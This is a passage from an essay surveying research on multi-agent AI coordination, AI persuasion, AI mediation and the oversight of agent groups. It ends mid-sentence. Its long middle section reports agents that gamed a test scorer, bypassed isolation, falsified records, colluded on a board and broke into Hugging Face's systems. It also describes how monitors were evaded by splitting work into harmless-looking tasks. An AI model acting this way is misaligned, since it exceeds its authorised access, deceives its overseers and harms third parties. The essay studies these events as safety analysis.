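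In the test with a lying source, one agent had to rely on four informants, for example to choose a route. One informant lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The informants' reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could catch the liar when its claims contradicted the others'. An agent needs nearly the opposite attitude in a hidden profile, where it has to believe a single colleague whose evidence goes against the consensus. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so it can't simply be more trusting or more suspicious than the other models.

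Still, more capable models don't always coordinate better. Sonnet 5 shared code better than Mythos Preview, which belongs to a more powerful line. Anthropic also notes that Mythos models were often quicker to lock others out before making peace. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups pooled information. Groups of GPT-5 agents with minimal reasoning did 75 percentage points worse than a single agent given all the facts, the largest gap among the 15 models.

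Newer models differ from older ones in both training and ability, and none of these experiments separates the two, so the improvement in Mythos 5 could come from better reasoning or from more practice at working with other agents. Anthropic is probably right that developers shouldn't count on coordination to appear without deliberate effort, but its results give no reason to think that today's failures to share facts or settle conflicts will last.

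Conformity may be harder to fix. Anthropic doesn't report whether newer models did better in the experiments with the branch names and the job queue, and there is no obvious reason they would. Two copies of a more capable model still have the same weights, and if both see the same best move, both will make it. To act differently, they need different information, a random choice, or a shared record of what the others have already taken.

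## Persuading people and finding common ground

When AI systems deal with people, they have to use ordinary language, and only as much as the person will read. Even so, they now change people's minds in text chats more than professional persuaders do, and researchers have a fairly good idea why.

### Debaters and fundraisers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Each person chatted by text with a partner without knowing whether it was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted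 with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions to persuade by providing information. They competed with five groups of people.

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors, with about five practice conversations each |
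| Coached elite debaters | Debaters who had also trained with a coaching tool |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers |

The experts could research the issues in advance and win bonuses of £1,000, and the canvassers also earned £140 an hour. The AI models were still more persuasive than the experts. Canvassers moved opinions by about 7 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI models moved them by about 13.

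Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then gave the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at key moments, but the AI remained ahead.

The fourth experiment measured donations, because getting people to give money is harder than changing their answers on a survey. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders were canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control conversation, Claude increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. The result may not carry over to monthly direct debits, because a pound received a few minutes earlier is easy to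 give away.

### The AI at a debater's pace

In the first experiment, the debaters' messages averaged 51 words and took 92 seconds. A model can write several times as much in a few seconds. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater before replying and keep its messages about as short.

The delay was simple to arrange, but the models followed the word limit only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the limit every day so that the average would come out right at the end:

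$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length they asked for on day $t$, $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average of 51 words, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 57 words halfway through, the new target would be $(51 - 0.5 \times 57)/0.5 = 45$ words.

The coached debaters tied with this slower, terser AI. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much, and it seemed more human to them than before.

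On this evidence, the AI beat the coached debaters by delivering about three times as many facts, which reflects greater capacity rather than greater skill. The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across the groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for it, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

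This gap in bandwidth was much smaller than the ones between machines. In a typed chat, one person can read far faster than the other can type, and the AI makes use of the difference. It couldn't do so as much in a spoken conversation, because a listener can't skim. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 230 words in the time it took to compose 51. Nobody in these experiments spoke, so it isn't known whether experts would do better aloud. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite studies that found video had only small benefits over text for political messages.

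The tie is also weaker evidence about skill than it might seem, because the AI's opponents were some of the best debaters in the world and had trained with its suggestions. An AI that matches them at their own pace would presumably beat an average volunteer at that pace, and most people would call that skill. The AI also used a strategy that works best at length. With only 51 words, a good question or a short story might have worked better than a few facts, but the experiment didn't test that.

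The full-speed comparison may have been hard on the humans, too, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had to forbid pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human side, but a real campaign office would have a file of ready-made paragraphs. Several people working from such a file could probably deliver far more than 12 claims in 15 minutes.

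Finally, the experiment slowed the AI and shortened its messages at the same time. The shorter messages more likely caused its weaker performance, because persuasion closely tracked the number of claims. But longer messages also contain more of other things, such as examples and answers to objections, which may explain part of the link between claims and persuasion.

### Which methods make a chatbot persuasive

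*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, gives better evidence on this because it varied the AI's methods at random. In the study, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The models received one of eight instructions. Some described techniques from psychology, such as *moral reframing* (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values). One told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, and another told it only to be as persuasive as it could.

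The instruction to use facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction, as did *deep canvassing*, in which campaigners draw out people's own experiences before making their case. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Training also affected how persuasive the chatbots were. In one method, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the open models, which had been 7.3. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven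 months apart differed by more than 1.6 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the training that follows the initial stage.

Giving the chatbot information about the person it was talking to made it more persuasive by less than half a point on average. Depending on the method, the information included the person's starting opinion and the reasons for it, sometimes along with age, gender and party. The small effect is reassuring for anyone worried about messages tailored to each voter's weaknesses. It also bears on Lawrence's theory that a narrow channel forces people to build good models of their listeners, because the chatbots persuaded people without much help from such a model. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they understand people well.

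GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Some of that advantage probably comes from answering the person's objections, though a conversation also contains more text.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Human fact-checkers and an AI model with web search assessed the claims, and 81% were accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training.

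| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average set-up and about seven in the most persuasive one.

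The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models probably make false claims because they have to produce many facts and run short of true ones that support their case. If so, a developer could make a chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive. In the later experiments with experts, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

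A person in one of these chats can read every word, but checking 22 claims would take much longer than the chat. Even the researchers used AI to check most of the 466,769 claims in their data.

### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

A mediator needs something different from a persuader, because success depends on what several people with opposing views will accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system to do this at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works with groups of about five people, as follows:

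1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on that member's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if the members had voted, and picks the winners.
5. The members rank a few of these statements themselves, then write criticisms of the one that comes first.
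6. The system drafts and ranks new statements that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again.

The voting rule in the fourth step matters a great deal. Suppose the system has three drafts about the voting age, and predicts these rankings for a group of five:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Lower it to 16 | Lower it for local elections only | Keep it at 18 |
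| Two | Keep it at 18 | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it to 16 |
| One | Lower it for local elections only | Lower it to 16 | Keep it at 18 |

If only first choices counted, the local-elections draft would come last. But three of the five members prefer it to lowering the age in general, and three prefer it to keeping the age at 18. The Schulze method, the kind of rule the system uses, compares drafts in pairs, so it would choose the local-elections draft. It also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model has written dozens of drafts.

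To compare the machine with people, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

That is a fairly narrow win over amateurs. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, and length made statements more popular. Members still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference between the two kinds in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

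Neither side could revise its statement in this comparison. In other groups, the machine revised its statement after criticism, and members preferred the revised version to the first about two-thirds of the time. Revision also gave minority opinions more weight. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a 29% weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

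Members' own opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share of groups whose members all took the same side of the issue rose from 23% to 39%. Groups didn't converge when people only read and rated each other's opinions, without a mediator. But they also seemed to converge in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, human or machine, who talks to each person privately and drafts a compromise.

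The machine has a capacity advantage, since it needs seconds where the human mediators needed several minutes, and it can write many drafts where a person writes one. But extra drafts only help if the mediator can predict which one the group will accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Predicting how five particular people will react to a paragraph looks more like social understanding than listing facts does. A fair test of skill would let human mediators, ideally professionals, write as many drafts as the machine and take their time choosing one.

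Tessler, Bakker and colleagues thought speed and scale mattered more than the narrow win. They tested groups of no more than five but expected the method to work for hundreds. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with a faster mediator, participants still have to read the statements, write their criticisms and come back for the next round, so their attention now limits the process. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives.

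People also disagree about whether these systems should aim for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus, and that a system built to maximise agreement may work against people reasoning freely with each other. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. That is true, but the machine picks statements by predicted approval, so it can also favour a vague statement that people approve of because it commits them to nothing.

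### Tests of emotional understanding

AI models also do very well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief (the correct answer) or sadness.

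Scores like these are weak evidence of social skill in everyday life. The question about Alfonso gives all the relevant facts in two sentences and lists the possible answers. A coworker would first have to notice that he is relieved, perhaps while he politely says he is sorry to see the supervisor go. The correct answers also come from experts or from psychological theories, and the models were very likely trained on texts about those theories. The questions for some of the tests are publicly available. Most of the people in the comparison were students or other volunteers, who may well have learned less theory than the models and still have been better at comforting a friend.

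Schlegel and colleagues say that real conversations are often ambiguous and may need longer attention to someone's history and personality. Newer tests try to include some of this, and their results don't support the idea that emotional intelligence is one general ability. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine models and found that those best at recognising emotions often failed to stay consistently empathetic while interacting. *AttuneBench* (2026) used conversations with people to test how well 11 models followed a person's feelings, inferred behaviour, predicted which response the person would prefer, and wrote responses. A model's rank on one of these tasks did little to predict its rank on the others. A high score for naming Alfonso's emotion is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would do on another emotional task.

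In the donation experiment's live conversations, people rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and more enjoyable to talk to, although it was instructed only to explain what donations achieve. Seeming empathetic in a ten-minute chat with a stranger is a real but limited social ability. It may also depend partly on writing more, since people felt less well understood by the AI that had to keep to a debater's pace.

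### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that people who talked to GPT-4o about politics still showed between 36% and 42% of the original persuasive effect a month later. A 9-point shift had shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. The effect was quite durable for a single conversation of about nine minutes.

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants from all four of their experiments, about five to ten months after most of them had taken part. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader had been a human or an AI. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues compared opinions from just before and just after the Habermas Machine sessions, so their results can't show whether the agreement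 lasted.

AI's lead over expert persuaders is well established for text chats with strangers who have agreed to spend ten or fifteen minutes on the subject. The lead depends on the AI being able to write at length, and most of the change in opinion fades within months. Friends, doctors and colleagues whom people already trust may be much harder to beat, and no one in these experiments had to decide anything as important as how to vote. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen the effect, but the researchers haven't tested that yet.

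The number of copies a model can run could matter more than its advantage in any single conversation. The canvassers each had about 10,000 conversations over their whole careers, while copies of a model could have that many in an afternoon. The copies would still need 10,000 people willing to talk to them, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that in mass persuasion, reaching people can matter more than how persuasive each message is.

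## The message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026

People had provided the means of communication for all the agent teams described so far. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found their own channel while the company was testing them separately. They sent each other over 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents bypassed the measures meant to isolate them and tried to falsify the records of their actions.

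*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents told each other. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the board and the records of about 1,300 agents, including their visible reasoning (what a model writes down before it acts). OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

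### A request for help

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a computer security test. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the *flag*. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of tasks have this problem.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to end up on the board when the company allowed them more reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

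Late on 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, concluded that the task was impossible and posted a message asking for ideas. Other agents found the message and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Another board, which some agents had started five hours earlier, never became as popular.

The messages were short strings of abbreviations, mostly in capitals. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood a message at once even when it seemed to lack necessary context. This may be because sender and reader were copies of the same model, or similar models, working on similar tasks. Lawrence describes how people model their listeners, and a copy may need to do much less of this because it can assume that the reader thinks as it does.

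Questions and requests were very common on the first evening, but soon most messages shared information. By the end of 13 July, the board held about 37,000 messages with information or ideas, 19,000 questions or requests, and 7,000 results. Excluding the files, each agent sent about 50 messages on average. A company with 1,200 employees could easily send that many in five days, but it seems less likely that 1,200 strangers could organise themselves as quickly as the agents did.

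### A right answer and a wrong belief

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without doing the task. A few hours later, another agent confirmed that the method worked, because the flag it had obtained from the program matched the one the method gave. Groups in hidden-profile experiments often fail to combine what their members know in this way.

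From then on, any agent on the board could have submitted the right flag. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would check how they had found the flag and fail them for cheating. They spent most of the following days trying to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

The agents couldn't easily find this out, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. Hundreds of agents agreed about the scorer, but their agreement didn't help because they had taken the idea from the same source.

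### Coordinators and projects

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841. It had much more of its computing budget left, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent became the most important coordinator on the board. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active, and many of the recipients passed parts of the work on to other agents.

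Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. But other agents sent about nine in ten assignments, so the board had many coordinators, none of them in overall command.

Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on each of the largest projects. In one, they tried to learn how the scorer worked, and in another, they tried to replace the impossible programs with versions that agents could solve. A smaller project, which the agents called RESETWATCH, shows how they built on each other's findings.

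The agents' machines sometimes restarted for no obvious reason. One agent asked whether others had seen this and whether they could cause a restart. Another volunteered to try, announced its experiment and never came back. Over the next ten minutes the others decided that the loss was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test. They suspected that the machines were running out of memory, but dropped this explanation when agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. Eventually one agent wrote a program that recorded restarts on the board automatically.

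This looks a lot like science, but not all of it was done well. One agent, with very little data, told a whole team to prepare for a wave of restarts that didn't come. The agents didn't expect the largest waves.

### Rules for a crowd

As the board filled up, even reading the list of messages became a burden. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. Five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. This time a few others joined in, and an agent that came across a mailbox the next day copied it because reading a mailbox would be quicker than reading the whole board. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. Unlike the letters in the naming game, this convention seems to have spread because it was useful.

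The agents also developed rules for things they shared. Each shared item had an owner, and any agent could post HOLD to make others wait or VETO to stop a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a spare copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it.

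Other agents followed the rules in name only. One proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then treated their silence as consent. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a queue and that its owner had ignored requests to pause.

Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered something unwanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check whether two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents sent a total of 429 signed messages, though at least one reader acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

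In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra says the investigators at first couldn't tell whether the holds and vetoes had any effect or were play-acting. They became convinced that the effect was real only when they had nearly all the agents' records and could follow whole projects from one agent to the next. Some doubt remains, because they had to rely on AI to read most of the material, and they warn that the AI may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

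### Risking one's own task

Some experiments could help only other agents. An agent's run was over once it submitted its answer, so it could reveal what the scorer did only by arranging for information to reach the board afterward. A mistake in the arrangement could also spoil the submission. Trying to replace an impossible program was even riskier, because an agent that failed would probably have no program left to work on.

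The main coordinator often appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and talked them into taking part. One agent had promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds, adding "please honor commit". The first agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value to the others, and decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment.

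The agent had "nothing to lose" because it had already seen a flag obtained by cheating. The agents called any agent with such a flag in its record "poisoned", and thought the scorer would fail it even if it later found a proper solution. Many volunteers therefore gave up only what they saw as a near-zero chance of passing.

Cotra also says the altruism had limits, and that agents accepted a risk if the benefit to others was large but not if it was small. The agent that first proposed the scorer experiments cancelled its own experiment a few minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high for what the others would learn.

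In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that phrases such as "sacrificed themselves" make the agents sound too human. The agents themselves used the word "sacrifice", but they learned to write from human text, so their choice of words is weak evidence about whether they felt anything.

Many agents shared discoveries even though sharing didn't benefit them, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any that left the general work to others while concentrating on their own task. Large human groups usually have some members who do that. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggests that the agents' training may have rewarded them as a group. If so, they may have helped strangers on the board out of a habit that training had rewarded.

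### Why nearly everyone joined in

The intrusion into Hugging Face began as a small part of the search for information about the scorer. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to obtain data it had no right to see. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and within hours hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion began. Over 90% of them took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

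That figure doesn't mean that 90% of OpenAI's agents would join an intrusion if they had the chance, because the company had started tens of thousands of agents on the test and most never found the board. The count also probably leaves out agents that read the board and left. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity clearly unethical and decided not to take part.

Few agents seem to have joined because another agent told them to. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons 100 agents gave during the busiest hour for joining, but didn't check its work closely. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 wanted access or credentials that might be generally useful. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others.

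The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In another case, an agent stopped because it considered a step unauthorised, but went ahead when a second agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. Bellina and colleagues had found that models give in to a group even when judging the length of a line, and here the group also offered help with a task that an agent couldn't do alone.

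Objections from other agents could work too. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. It is odd that an agent objected to a polite email during an intrusion, but the exchange suggests that one well-timed objection could change what others did. The investigators found only between three and six agents that considered telling a person what was going on, and none that tried.

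### How much the exchange achieved

Wijk and colleagues credit the board with several results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Each result fell short of what the agents were aiming for.

| Project | What the agents achieved by 13 July | What they didn't achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the scorer worked | Part of the command that started it | A reliable way to fool it |
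| Replace impossible programs | Solvable versions of many programs | Getting the test to use them |
| Understand the restarts | Automatic records of when they happened | Causing one on purpose |
| Search Hugging Face for clues | Access to internal systems and some private data | Information that helped them fool the scorer |

The first row is the strongest evidence that communication helped, because no agent could have learned what the scorer did with its own answer, however clever it was or long it worked. In the other rows, it is harder to separate the benefit of communication from the benefit of having hundreds of agents try things. A few individual agents made the main advances against Hugging Face, and with that many attempts, an agent might have made them without the board. But the board let others build on each advance within hours.

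A fair test would be to run the same agents on the same tasks without a board. The agents that never found the board aren't a good control group, because agents with impossible tasks and large budgets were more likely to find it. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test, and the company says it has blocked even its own researchers from using the main model.

Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. OpenAI reports that none of this work improved the agents' scores, the simplest measure of its value.

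The group also ended too abruptly to show what it might have done with more time. Around 1:30 am on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and the investigators don't know why. All 11 agents they identified as the main coordinators of the intrusion were gone by then or soon after. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

The messages outlasted the agents that wrote them. According to Cotra's reading of OpenAI's report, agents running on a different model found the old board on 19 July, built on its contents, and finally replaced the programs. An agent's memory normally ends with its run, but the board allowed one group to continue another's unfinished work, much as people do with written records.

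### A test score or a wider aim

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and names four causes: cheating to get a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from each other. It traces the board to training, where its models learn to work with other agents through an official tool. Its technical report describes rare cases during training in which agents without the tool came across notes that others had left on a shared service and began using the service to cooperate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Improvised boards had appeared as early as May.

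So the agents hadn't invented cooperation from nothing in July, which fits Anthropic's finding that coordination doesn't emerge from intelligence alone. Still, they probably hadn't practised anything like the whole episode. Cotra points out that training could have taught them to look for a board and to break out of their isolation, but they had to plan multi-day projects themselves.

OpenAI also calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, but describes the group as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Wijk and colleagues similarly report that the agents worked together on large projects but also clashed and made mistakes. They found that the agents mostly aimed to fool an automatic scorer and only rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

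Cotra is more worried about what the agents were willing to do. Earlier cheating by AI agents typically lasted minutes or hours and involved one agent, while these agents pursued plans over several days and took risks for each other. They also gained access and gathered information that might be useful to the group, without a clear idea of how it would help.

Others see much less in it. ndurner argues in *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* that OpenAI set the models' goal, provided the tools and switched off safeguards, and that the models maximised the reward they were given, as such systems have long done. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog points out that even score-seeking is a motive people have inferred from the agents' behaviour, and that the incident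 doesn't establish the further steps to an AI takeover.

The sceptics are probably right that the agents' ultimate aim was to pass the test. Nearly everything the agents did makes sense as an attempt to do so, and nothing suggests that they wanted Hugging Face's data for its own sake. But ndurner wrote before the detailed reports came out, and the comparison with a single system maximising its own reward doesn't explain why agents worked on experiments whose results they would never see. They seem to have been trying to get a passing score for the group as well as for themselves. Although their aim was narrow, it led hundreds of them into another company's systems.

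Cotra takes some comfort from how little the agents thought about people, but doubts that this would hold in other circumstances. She thinks the agents would probably have put the same effort into fooling people if the ExploitGym paper had said that people check the results.

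## Overseeing exchanges too large and too fast for people to read

OpenAI's agents posted 70,000 messages and files to their message board in less than a week. They wrote to each other in abbreviated English, so a person could in principle have read all of it. But someone unfamiliar with the abbreviations might need about 30 seconds per message. At that rate, reading everything would take 583 hours, or nearly 15 weeks of full-time work, even with each file counted as one short message.

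The board was also the smaller part of the evidence. To find out why an agent had posted something, investigators needed its transcript, which recorded its actions and written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens. If the average was one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all of them.

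The three investigators had six days and spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI on its model GPT-5.6 Sol. By their last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute. They gave most of the reading to agents running on this model, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

### What the AI readers got wrong

The AI readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

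The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One of the July agents had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The reader that summarised this didn't make the deception clear. When Wijk and colleagues asked a second reader to review the episode, it concluded that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

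Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the readers lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if the readers had lied. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. Still, they say an investigation like theirs would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems during security tests. The search led Anthropic to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth. Anthropic found those transcripts only while gathering material to share with METR.

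Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts alone, at a minute each, would take one person about 77 years of full-time work. But Claude never reviewed the other 98%, so the result depends on whether the first scan looked for the right signs.

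### Four separate difficulties

More readers would solve only some of the problems that people face in overseeing a group of agents.

| Difficulty | Example | Would more readers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and speed | 70,000 messages and files in under a week | Yes, if they finish in time to act |
| Channels that aren't in language | Caches, or numbers that pass on a preference | Hardly, because people see only numbers |
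| Group behaviour that no single agent shows | Sellers that match prices without sending messages | Only if they compare the agents' records |
| Reviewers that are copies of what they review | A model checking its own copies' work | Not if the extra readers are also copies |

Oversight has to be fast to stop an incident rather than only explain it afterwards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. But it had turned off its monitoring systems for these tests, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly a working monitor would have noticed.

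*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists four things that overseers can examine: a model's internal state, its written reasoning, its actions, and its communication with other agents. The institute interviewed 25 experts for the underlying report. If agents passed each other caches instead of text, overseers would need tools for interpreting the caches.

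### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for a spying campaign. The hackers had Claude split the work into tasks that each looked harmless, then gave those tasks to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch this. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation uses the case to argue that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to a group.

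Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitors that look at one agent's record at a time fail against this tactic. As far as he knows, all current monitoring methods work that way. A monitor that compares agents might do better, but it would have far more to read at once, and it would have to identify which agents were working on the same thing, which the hackers had no reason to make obvious.

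Developers seldom test groups of AI agents before release. Anderson found only two kinds of group test in developers' safety reports: some basic tests of Claude Opus 5 in teams, and a simulated business competition between agents. Even a thorough test of one agent can't show how a large group would develop over several days.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

Developers often use one model to check another's work, which is most useful when the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

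To see what this means for oversight, imagine a reviewer that answers each question itself and objects if its answer differs from the author's. Let $q$ be the chance that the reviewer is also wrong when the author is wrong, and $a$ the chance that they then give the same wrong answer. The reviewer misses this share of the author's errors:

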